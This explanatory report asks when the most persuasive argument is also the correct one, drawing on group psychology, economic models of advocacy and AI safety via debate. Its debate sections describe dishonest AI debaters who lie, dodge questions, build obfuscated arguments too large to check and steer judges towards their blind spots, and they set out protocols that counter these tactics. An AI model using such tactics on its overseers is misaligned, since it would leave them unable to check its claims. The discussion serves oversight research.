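# Persuasiveness versus correctness when human groups judge competing arguments

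## What it means for the winning argument to be the right one

Juries, committees, debate audiences and reviewers of plans settle questions by hearing arguments for rival answers and then choosing one. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied for decades how often the winning argument is also the argument for the right answer, and what makes that more or less likely. AI researchers have joined them more recently. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person, or a weaker AI system, decides between them, so that people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

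In this report, a *judge* is anyone who must decide between competing arguments, alone or in a group. The official who presides over a court is a *trial judge*. An *advocate* is a person or AI system that argues for one side, whether or not it believes that side is right. The *verdict* is the answer or side that the judge or group picks.

### A wrong answer that is easy to defend

Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The choices are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

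Most people choose "cannot be determined" because the problem never states whether Linda is married. The right answer is "yes", because a married person is looking at an unmarried person whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) used this puzzle in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* to study how people respond to an argument against their own answer. The usual argument for the wrong answer starts from a true premise, that Linda's status is unknown, and wrongly infers that the answer is unknown too. A listener catches this mistake only by going through both cases.

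Now imagine five people discussing the puzzle. Four say "cannot be determined" and point to the missing fact about Linda. The fifth has seen that the answer is "yes", explains it badly, and gives in. The group's verdict is "cannot be determined". The argument about the missing fact was *persuasive*: persuasiveness is how far an argument or advocate moves judges towards its side, whatever the truth. Correctness belongs to the answer, and no vote changes it. (Real groups do far better on this puzzle than the invented one.)

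Trouche and colleagues also wrote a variant of the puzzle that asks whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. In this version the answer does depend on the missing fact, so "cannot be determined" is right. The tempting argument for that answer is almost word for word the same in both puzzles, so a judge who goes by how it sounds will be wrong in one of them.

### When someone can show that an answer is right

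The Linda puzzle is an *intellective task*, a problem with an answer that someone can show to be correct. A *judgmental task*, at the other end of the scale, is a question for which nobody can show any answer to be correct at the time of deciding. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin drew this distinction in 1980. It rests on *demonstrability*, the extent to which someone who has the right answer can show others, by means they accept, that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis set out the conditions for demonstrability in 1986, and Levine and Smith restate them in *Group Cognition* (2013).

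The group must agree on a verbal or mathematical system for working out answers. Even the Linda puzzle may not meet this condition. One group of Swiss students accepted that the logic led to "yes", but objected that "married" and "not married" do not cover everybody, since widowers and people in civil unions may fit neither. Trouche and colleagues found the objection defensible and left the group out of their analysis.

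There must be enough information to reach the answer within that system. The Linda puzzle provides enough, though it does not appear to. By contrast, Richardson and Keil (2022), in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, asked children and adults what fruit most people in the world call their favourite. A large enough survey would find the true answer, but five people cannot derive it through discussion, however well they argue.

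For the right argument to win, at least one group member must know the right answer and have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Someone who reaches that answer by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning cannot show others why it is right. In one online experiment with the Linda puzzle, nine people correctly answered "yes" but gave no correct justification. A typical faulty reason was that Patrick is unmarried and Linda is looking at him.

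Finally, the other group members must be able to recognise a correct answer. *The more the merrier?* (2018), a study of group size, defines high demonstrability by this condition alone. A problem qualifies if people who failed to solve it are still likely to recognise a solution that somebody else proposes. People who cannot recognise a correct answer have to judge by something else, often the speaker's manner. The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Its value depends on the speaker's *calibration*, the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right.

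Few tasks meet every condition in full, and Levine and Smith place most of them between the intellective and judgmental ends. Algebra problems are near the intellective end, while mock-jury decisions and matters of attitude are near the judgmental end. Some tasks are mixed, like a card game Laughlin used in which players try to discover a hidden rule, such as "diamonds", from the cards that fit it. Players can show that a proposed rule contradicts the cards already on the table, but when several rules still fit, they cannot show which one to test next, and groups often go with the most popular. Partial demonstration helps in other tasks too. Richardson and Keil point out that knowing the distance from New York to Chicago does not give the distance from New York to Cleveland, but it helps rule out some bad guesses.

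Groups typically decide differently depending on where a question falls on the scale. When a problem's solution is obvious once somebody states it, the group tends to adopt the right answer if even one member has it, a pattern called "truth wins". On vocabulary and general-knowledge questions, the right answer usually needs a second supporter. On judgmental questions, the larger faction tends to prevail, a pattern called "majority wins".

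Researchers have recently tried to measure where tasks fall on the scale instead of judging by eye. In *The Task Space* (2026), a study of how tasks affect team performance, a panel of 121 online workers rated 102 laboratory tasks, including on a scale from 0 (judgmental) to 1 (intellective). Separate questions covered the conditions, such as whether others would accept a solver's explanation as correct without contest. The paper also warns against relying on broad labels, since a crossword and an equation are both intellective but require different knowledge and allow different amounts of collaboration. When the researchers ran 20 tasks with individuals and groups, the groups' advantage varied almost as much within one well-known set of task types as it did overall.

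Two cautions apply to the rest of the evidence. First, Laughlin's *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (2011) reports that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals, but it concentrates on problems with demonstrable solutions. Second, *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* (2022) argues that the conditions for demonstrability suit ongoing teams poorly, where expertise varies between members and the work has many parts. In a business plan, for example, anyone can check the budget's arithmetic, but nobody can check the sales forecast until the year is over.

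### Groups that argue and groups that listen

Discussions of this subject often conflate two quite different settings. Members of a problem-solving group argue among themselves, while the audience at a public debate only decides between cases made by outside advocates. Courts in many countries use an *adversarial procedure*, in which opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral party decides. Jurors experience both settings, since they listen to lawyers and then argue among themselves in private.

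In a student group discussing Linda and Patrick, those who say "cannot be determined" believe it, and they have every reason to drop it once they see the two cases. An advocate hired to defend the same answer might understand the puzzle perfectly and still keep arguing for it, perhaps by bringing up widowers. A debate with one advocate per side also guarantees that someone argues for the right answer, whereas in a group of people arguing for their own views, it may have four supporters or none.

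The number of people on each side matters when a jury deliberates, but hardly matters when a single judge hears two advocates. Levine and Smith list four reasons why large factions prevail on judgmental questions: they have more arguments and more speaking time, they can reward and punish, people in a minority doubt themselves, and everyone wants to reach agreement. All four can operate in a jury room, but none applies to a single judge when the advocates are evenly matched. So a finding that truth wins among students solving puzzles is, on its own, weak evidence about a jury hearing two barristers, and the weaknesses of jury deliberation are weak evidence about a debate before one judge.

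### How researchers check verdicts against the truth

The basic method is to choose questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges do not. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, collected 279 written explanations that teams had given for their answers to reasoning problems. They showed raters two explanations at a time and asked which team had justified its answer better. When one team's answer was more accurate, chance alone would lead raters to pick that team's explanation 50% of the time. Untrained raters picked it 62.2% of the time, and six raters with a background in teaching logic picked it 74.4% of the time.

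Those averages depend on the mix of problems, because results varied widely from one problem to another. Untrained raters favoured the more accurate side 98% of the time on one pattern-completion puzzle but 52% of the time on a simple probability problem, where the experts did so 44% of the time. On one critical-reasoning question, the untrained raters favoured the more accurate side only 36% of the time, so they usually found the explanations for the less accurate answers more convincing.

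The 62.2% figure may also overstate how much correctness itself swayed the raters. The same raters preferred explanations from teams of 21 to those from teams of 5 about 82% of the time. Stronger teams may both find the right answer and write better. If so, some of the apparent preference for truth is a preference for better writing.

Studies of live persuasion face a similar problem because the judges may already have known the answer. The right side's win rate doesn't show whether the arguments helped unless we also know the judges' *baseline accuracy*, which is how often they are right without having heard any argument. Suppose the right side wins 60 of 100 debates. If the judges would have been right 75 times on their own, the debates reduced their correct verdicts by 15. If they would have been right 40 times, the debates added 20. If they would have been right 60 times, the debates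 didn't change the total, though they may have changed 20 verdicts from wrong to right and another 20 from right to wrong.

Real results also show why judges' final accuracy should be compared with their starting accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their answer before and after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. One AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, finished at 79% but had started at 85%, a drop small enough that chance could explain it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) instead asked the question of judges who saw no debate. This avoids any effect of making people commit to an answer first, but it cannot show which individual judges changed their minds.

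A baseline does not correct for unequal advocates. Suppose a strong advocate wins 70% of debates against a weaker opponent, whichever side she argues. If she chooses her side and picks the correct one in 80 debates out of 100, the correct side will win 56 of those 80, plus 6 of the 20 in which her opponent argues it. The correct side therefore wins 62 of the 100 debates, even though being correct did not make either advocate more likely to win.

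Assigning sides at random removes any link between an advocate's skill and whether her side is correct. Having the same advocate argue each side of the same question also makes it possible to measure the *truth advantage*, which is how much more often an advocate wins when assigned the correct side than when assigned the wrong one. An advocate who wins 70% of the time on either side has a truth advantage of zero. If she won 70% of the time with the correct side and 50% with the wrong one, it would be 20 points.

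Truth advantage and baseline accuracy measure different things, and a study needs both. If judges are right 60% of the time and ignore the arguments, there will still be a truth advantage of 20 points, because an advocate will win 60% of debates on the correct side and 40% on the wrong side.

AI advocates make side-swapping easy, since one model can argue both sides with the same general ability. Carro and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.5 and also swapped the order of the arguments, in case judges favoured an argument because of its position on the page. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one advocate, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In their version, the judge can question that advocate. The comparison isolates the effect of a rival advocate. In this study, consultancy did not make human judges more accurate.

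Debaters of equal general ability may not try equally hard when one has to defend a falsehood. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position, so they required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with its side. A human advocate may also argue half-heartedly for something she thinks is false. The correct side can therefore have an advantage because judges are discerning or because opposing advocates are reluctant to lie, and only the advantage from discerning judges would last against an advocate who lies well.

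### Realism or a known answer

When people argue, they expect better arguments to go with truer conclusions. Marcoci and colleagues say this assumption underlies deliberation in groups as different as juries and scientific teams. Testing it requires a known correct answer, which is missing in the disputes that people most need arguments to settle. As Levine and Smith note, a guilty verdict may be correct in an absolute sense even if no juror can demonstrate that it is.

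Every kind of evidence therefore involves a trade-off. Logic puzzles have certain answers, but they put all the relevant facts in the question, and the outcome has no consequences. Carro and colleagues came closer to reproducing real ignorance by choosing settled questions about unfamiliar technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aircraft or merely concerned exploratory research. Their judges did not know the answers, but other people did, and an advocate could have learned them in training. In a dispute over an untried plan, neither side could have learned the answer beforehand.

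Court records offer real stakes and lawyers who are trying to win, but rarely an independent way to tell which verdicts were right. It is even harder to tell whether a group chose the right plan, because carrying out the winning plan shows how it went but not how the rejected one would have gone.

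## What theory predicts when rival advocates address a judge

In their models, economists and computer scientists stipulate which side is right, assume the advocates care only about winning, and work out what the advocates would say and what a sensible judge would conclude. The results depend mostly on how much the judge can check.

### When the judge can check nothing

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. It has one adviser who knows the facts and one decision-maker who does not, and their interests only partly agree.

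Suppose a department needs a budget between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely. The department head knows the right figure but always wants 10 more. The finance director wants to grant the right figure. If the director believed the head's number, the head would add 10. The director would learn to subtract 10, the head would start adding 20, and soon the director could learn nothing from the head's numbers.

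The head can still credibly send a coarser message, that the need is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). The director then grants 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the true need is exactly 30, the head would like 40, which is equally far from both grants. She prefers the smaller grant when the need is below 30 and the larger when it is above 30, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted 25 more than the right figure, even this coarser message would not be credible, and the director would learn nothing.

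When two advocates each want to win a yes-or-no question, each will argue for their own side whether or not it is true. The judge should therefore ignore them both, and her accuracy should be no better than if she had heard neither. But Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that when a question has several parts, two experts can reveal everything if the judge can ask each of them about an aspect on which that expert has no reason to mislead her. For example, one expert might want a larger road budget without caring how the towns divide it, while the other favours one town without caring about the total. The judge can ask the first about the division and the second about the total.

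In practice, speakers have reasons not to lie, contrary to what the theory assumes. Witnesses risk a perjury charge, experts have reputations to protect, and many people dislike lying. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, found that competing experts helped laboratory jurors even where the theory implied that jurors should ignore them.

Penalizing lies makes honest communication possible, but it also makes the prediction less definite. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) studies a game in which a report costs the sender more the further it strays from the truth. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the game's most informative equilibrium, the decision-maker learns all she needs, whether she hears one sender or two. The game also has equilibria in which she learns less than she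 needs, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium real people will reach.

### When advocates can hide evidence but not forge it

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) assumed that the judge can check more. Advocates in their model may withhold evidence, such as documents or test results, but cannot fake it.

With a single advocate, the judge has to draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose a house seller has an inspection report. If it is excellent, the seller shows it. A buyer who knows that every seller has a report will then treat silence as bad news, so sellers with good reports show theirs too, followed by those with mediocre reports, until only the seller with the worst report stays silent. This works only if the buyer knows what evidence exists and is suspicious enough not to be fooled when a seller withholds it.

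A judge who hears from rival advocates does not need to be suspicious of them. Kim (2016) explains in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* that evidence that hurts one party helps the other, so one of them will produce it. The result most favourable to adversarial procedure in this literature is that even an unsophisticated judge ends up fully informed, provided the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

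This result, however, requires both advocates to have access to all the relevant evidence and the judge to understand it once she sees it. Kim drops the first assumption. In his model, each litigant privately consults an expert, who may or may not find something. Suppose the plaintiff's expert finds evidence that favours the defendant, while the defendant's expert finds nothing. The plaintiff keeps quiet, the defendant has nothing to show, and the evidence never reaches the judge. She cannot tell whether a litigant who presents nothing is hiding evidence or found none.

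The judge can still learn a little from a litigant's silence. Suppose the two sides are equally likely to be right, an expert finds evidence 80% of the time, and the evidence points the right way 80% of the time. If the judge believes that only the plaintiff consulted an expert, and the plaintiff shows nothing, Kim's formula gives a 70% chance that the defendant is right. If she had seen a finding for the defendant, the chance would be 80%. If she believes that both sides consulted experts, and neither shows anything, the two silences cancel out and the chance is 50%. It is also 50% if each side produces a favourable expert, the familiar "battle of the experts". Kim concludes that, for the same amount of expert advice, a court decides more accurately with experts it appoints itself.

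### When advocates can refute more than they can prove

Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi (1995) studied the intermediate case, in which advocates can prove some things but not everything. Laughlin's card game is one example, since players can refute a rule but not prove one. Many alibis are similar. A man may be unable to prove that he spent the evening at home, but a dated photograph of him in a bar would refute that claim.

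Lipman and Seppi showed that a judge hearing rival advocates can reach the truth by believing a claim until somebody refutes it. The speakers must know the same facts and have conflicting interests, and for every false claim, at least one speaker must have evidence that contradicts it and a reason to use that evidence. Under these conditions, little proof is needed because nobody has to establish the whole truth. The judge also doesn't need to know much about what the speakers want.

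The weak point is the assumption that one of the speakers has the relevant evidence. A prosecutor who has never heard of a photograph cannot produce it. Some claims, such as a forecast of next year's sales, cannot be refuted yet. In other cases a refutation exists but the honest side cannot find it, a possibility that has worried computer scientists more than economists.

Advocates can disagree about what the facts mean even when the judge has all of them. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that must choose between two interpretations of the same evidence, such as two economists' estimates of damages. A perfect court always picks the interpretation under which the evidence is more likely. Both parties then offer the interpretation that makes the evidence most likely, because a rival could beat any exaggeration by exaggerating less.

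A court that makes mistakes gives each party a reason to exaggerate. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but pays more if it does. When this trade-off differs between the parties, the average award favours the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or as evidence increases.

### What advocates cost

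All these models take the advocates' knowledge as given, but someone has to pay for gathering the evidence. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) asked why anyone would hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. In their model, an employer cannot see how hard an investigator has looked and may only be able to tie pay to the decision that follows. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged, as does one who never looked, so it is hard to reward the first without rewarding the second. Two advocates, each of whom gains when the evidence supports her own side, both have a reason to search.

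In Kim's model, advocates have a similar advantage. A court that wants only to be right may decline to pay for an expert whose findings could mislead it, while a litigant who wants to win will pay. At some prices, then, the choice is between a partisan expert and no expert.

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that much of this effort is waste, because the parties duplicate each other's work and pay for misleading information. In the simplest version of the contest formula named after him, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If two equal opponents are fighting over $100,000, each does best to spend $25,000. Together they spend half the amount at stake, yet each has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if neither had spent anything. In Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment, adding a second sender roughly doubled the total spent on misreporting without improving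 decisions.

Dewatripont and Tirole have in mind effort that finds evidence a judge can check, while Tullock's objection applies most strongly to effort that only makes a case look better, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. How much good advocates do depends on which kind of effort wins cases.

### How truth and skill combine, and what a larger jury adds

A small calculation shows what can happen when the better advocate has the worse case. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience and not estimated from any experiment. Suppose a judge picks the correct side with probability

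1 / (1 + e^−(t + s))

where *t* is the truth advantage and *s* is the skill gap in favour of the correct side. If the correct side has the weaker advocate, *s* is negative. Both are on the scale of log-odds, on which zero means a 50% chance. Froeb and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for their error-prone court, with the relative likelihood of the two interpretations in place of *t* and *s*.

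When *t* = 1 and the advocates are equally skilled, the judge is right 73% of the time. Each advocate therefore wins 73% of debates when arguing the correct side and 27% when arguing the wrong side, a truth advantage of 46 percentage points.

Suppose one advocate is better by 1.5 and a coin toss decides which side she argues. The judge is right 92% of the time when the better advocate has the correct side and 38% of the time when she has the wrong side, for an average of 65%.

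Adding more judges can lower accuracy. Suppose eleven judges hear the same speeches, decide independently and vote. When the better advocate has the correct side, the majority is almost certain to be right. When she has the wrong side, each judge has a 38% chance of being right, and the chance that at least six are right is only 20%. Average accuracy across the two cases falls to 60%. A very large jury would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, so its average accuracy would be 50%.

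| Truth advantage (*t*) | Skill gap, on a random side | One judge | Majority of eleven | Very large jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 72% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 90% | over 99% | nearly 100% |

The second and third rows start only seven points apart but move in opposite directions with a large jury. More judges help when the truth advantage exceeds the skill gap, because the typical judge then leans towards the truth even when the weaker advocate defends it. When the skill gap is larger, adding judges makes the better advocate more certain to win, whichever side she is on.

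This may seem to contradict Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. As stated in *The doctrinal paradox* (2018), the theorem says that if jurors act independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that a majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. In the third row, each judge is right 65% of the time, yet the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows.

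The conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem do not hold here. The judges decide independently after hearing the speeches, but they all hear the same speeches, so across many debates their errors tend to coincide, with a correlation of about 0.33 between any two judges. Within a single debate their errors are independent, but when the better advocate is on the wrong side, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely. Tests with AI judges have also found shared errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

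### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The calculation takes the truth advantage as given. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give a reason it might be large. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent has to refute only one part of it.

In the clearest case, a judge with very limited abilities decides a question she could not answer alone. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when the true number is 78,498. The judge cannot count them, but she can require Alice to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is false and the two parts add up to it, at least one part must also be false. Alice's opponent, Bob, points to a false half, Alice has to split it again, and after about 20 rounds they are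 arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test whether that last number is prime.

Computer scientists describe what a judge can do by the class of problems she can settle. Working alone, she can settle problems that she can solve in a reasonable number of steps. If a helper supplies an answer, she can also settle problems whose solutions she can check, a class called NP. If two perfect debaters take turns arguing, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in games such as Go with a limit on the number of turns.

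Irving and colleagues also illustrate the process with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided as soon as she felt sure might have chosen Bali after the second statement or Alaska after the third. The debate should therefore end only when one side has nothing more to say that could change her mind.

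They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an AI judge. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. This strongly supports a narrow version of the claim, in which debaters can choose which pixels to show but cannot lie about them, much like Milgrom and Roberts's litigants. The liar also had to name a digit at the start. When the liar could switch digits during the game, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4%.

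A liar has more room to change the story when the debate is in human language. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates from 2019 in which people argued over physics puzzles, and the dishonest debater dodged questions or reinterpreted earlier statements as convenient. Their remedy was to let a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not communicate with each other. A liar must then either settle the whole story in advance or risk giving contradictory answers. In theory, this extends debate to a class of problems even larger than PSPACE. Human debaters have to improvise the copies, for example by playing in teams of two.

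Irving and colleagues themselves regard the central claim as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical study, divides questions in roughly the same way as the distinction between intellective and judgmental tasks. Its examples range from a system of algebraic equations to a choice between two immigration policies. On questions like the policy choice, misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to defeat the correct answer.

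### Arguments too large to check

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always find which half of Alice's count is false. The 2018 proof ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them with an *obfuscated argument*, which is so large that the honest side cannot find its flaw.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a thousand technical steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell where the mistake is. Under the usual rules, he has to pick a step to challenge. If he picks at random, he has a one in a thousand chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, Alice successfully defends a true step and wins. Alice may not know where the mistake is either, in which case even honest questioning would not reveal it. Barnes and colleagues met this problem in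 their work with human debaters.

In the economists' models, an advocate who has the evidence can always use it, so Bob's problem cannot arise. He has all of Alice's argument in front of him and would gain by refuting it, but he cannot do the necessary work in the time available.

One solution is to make Alice write out her argument so fully that the judge could check any part of it. An earlier protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and co-authors (2024) does this, and an honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But the full argument may be enormous, and debate was attractive because nobody had to write it out.

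*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. Alice, the "prover", still breaks her argument into steps. Bob, the "estimator", gives a probability that each step is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a step and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

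In the thousand-step argument, Bob can give every step a probability of 99.9%, which implies about one mistake in the thousand steps, enough to undermine the conclusion. Alice wants to show that he is too pessimistic about some step. Suppose, to simplify the scoring, that she gains 0.001 when she picks a true step and loses 0.999 when she picks the false one. She doesn't know which step is false, so her gains and losses average out to zero and she can't expect to win. Under the old rules, the same ignorance protected her.

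Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about their protocol. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, but only if she can find a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion would survive small changes in the probabilities of its steps. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.)

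The stability condition excludes some good arguments. If all thousand of Alice's steps are true and her conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still give each step a 99.9% chance of being true, and her argument fails even though his estimates are almost exactly right. A software engineer who supports her code with many overlapping tests is in a better position, because doubts about any one test hardly matter. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim whether it is true or false. This may be a sensible precaution when supervising an AI system, but a jury or committee that followed the same rule would sometimes reject the right answer because its best defence was long and small doubts about each step could defeat it.

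### Mistakes that judges share

Even if the problem of obfuscated arguments were solved, the judge could still make mistakes. The proofs assume that human judgement gives correct answers to the small questions that remain at the end of a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate conditions for debate to work.

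Random errors by judges matter less than errors that all lean the same way. People tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe rather than by whether its logic is valid, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Irving and colleagues worried about what would happen if a debater opened with a falsehood that the judge already believed. One remedy they suggested was a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges.

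In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) sketched an analysis of when using a jury works. Capable debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, so a systematic error does more damage than its frequency in everyday questions would suggest. A jury helps if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but voting can amplify a bias they share. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, includes biased judgement and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

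The formula from the jury example leads to the same conclusion. A prejudice that every judge holds against the correct answer has the same effect as a skill gap, except that equalising the advocates does not remove it. If the prejudice is worth 1.5 and the truth advantage is 1, each judge is right 38% of the time and a majority of eleven is right 20% of the time, even when the advocates are equally skilled. Assigning sides at random does not correct for the prejudice on that question, because it counts against the correct answer whichever advocate argues for it.

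So how differently the jurors err matters more than how many there are, and different errors may be hard to arrange. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of AI judges, found that mixing models from different families did not by itself make their errors independent when all received the same instructions. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests changing the design of the debate instead, including when to consult the human judges and how to train them, but only as a partial remedy.

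## The argumentative theory of reasoning

Belief bias is one of many faults that psychologists have found in human reasoning. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think their colleagues have misread many of these faults, because most experiments test people who are reasoning alone. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could exchange arguments. If so, the abilities that work well in a disagreement may work badly for someone thinking alone. The theory also predicts which disagreements should end with the right answer.

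Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" narrowly to mean finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion. Someone who recognises a face also reaches a conclusion, but without considering any reasons for it.

### The theory step by step

Reasoning often fails to correct people's intuitions, although the older view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that it helps individuals do this. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10. According to *Natural born arguers*, which applies the argumentative theory to education, only about 15% get it right. The usual argument for the wrong answer is that $1 and 10 cents make $1.10, which is true but ignores the $1 difference in price.

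Mercier and Sperber's alternative has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or lying, so listeners do not believe everything they hear.
2. A speaker whom the listener does not fully trust can still convince her by giving reasons. Reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating such reasons.
3. Speakers want to convince, so people look for arguments for their own side and settle for the first passable one.
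4. Listeners want to learn what is true without being misled, so people examine other people's arguments more strictly than their own, especially when they disagree with the conclusion.

When people disagree but all want the right answer, each will argue for one view and the others will test it, so the group should tend to reach a good answer.

In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2016) gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin merely tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her plans. Unlike the department head in the cheap-talk model, Martin has given her something to check against what she already knows.

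The same example shows why speakers might be lazy. Suppose Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah might object that her own commute would be longer, that she has had the longer one for years, or that the route is unpleasant. Martin could prepare an answer to each objection, but it is less work to wait and see which one she raises.

The argumentative theory depends on listeners being reasonably good at recognising sound arguments. Listeners who could not tell good arguments from bad would do better to ignore arguments altogether, and then nobody would gain by offering any. Popular summaries often reduce the theory to the claim that reasoning evolved to win arguments. Mercier and Sperber's own abstract is easy to read that way, since it describes skilled arguers as "not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views." In their reply to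 commentators, Mercier and Sperber call this the misunderstanding they are "most eager to correct" and explain that the article said more about speakers because psychologists had studied them more.

According to the theory, people argue for whatever they benefit from having others believe, which is only sometimes true. The hopeful conclusion therefore applies to a group of engineers who all want their bridge to stand, but not to two barristers who each want to win.

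### How people treat their own side

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Mercier now prefers the name "myside bias" because people don't try to confirm every claim, and are often good at finding fault with those they reject.

In studies from 1985 and 1991, David Perkins and Deanna Kuhn asked people to consider questions such as what causes school failure, and then to defend their views. Most did not anticipate objections. But when Kuhn and co-workers asked mock jurors for a verdict and then showed them a different one, nearly all the jurors could argue against the alternative. Mercier and Sperber interpret these results as showing that people can find counterarguments but seldom look for any against their own views.

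An experiment with the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, supports this reading. People see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and a rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose E and 4. Erica Dawson and colleagues (2002) replaced the rule with a stereotype about a group of people. More than 50% of participants who belonged to the group and wanted to refute an unflattering stereotype chose correctly, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition. A limit on mental capacity would not explain this difference, since the logic was equally hard for everyone.

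People also argue against unwelcome facts instead of just ignoring them. Peter Ditto and colleagues gave participants a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency and asked them to list anything in their medical history that might have distorted the result. Those with a bad result listed more than those with a good one.

### Rejecting one's own argument

These studies compare different arguments, so people might criticise their opponents' arguments more just because those arguments are worse. To rule this out, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge their own arguments, which they believed someone else had written.

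They recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise. In a problem of this type, a participant might read that a shop sells apples and none of them is organic, then decide what follows about the shop's fruit. Participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice.

Participants then saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument attributed to another participant. On one problem, the researchers switched the two answers. Participants who had answered wrongly saw the right answer labelled as their own, and their actual answer and explanation attributed to the other person. Those who had answered correctly saw a common wrong answer labelled as their own. Participants could then keep the answer labelled as their own or accept the other one.

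A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. The last four rows of the table cover only people who did not notice the switch.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Right before the switch | 41% | 43% |
| Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
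| Rejected their own argument for the right answer | 41% | 43% |
| Right after the switch | 62% | 64% |

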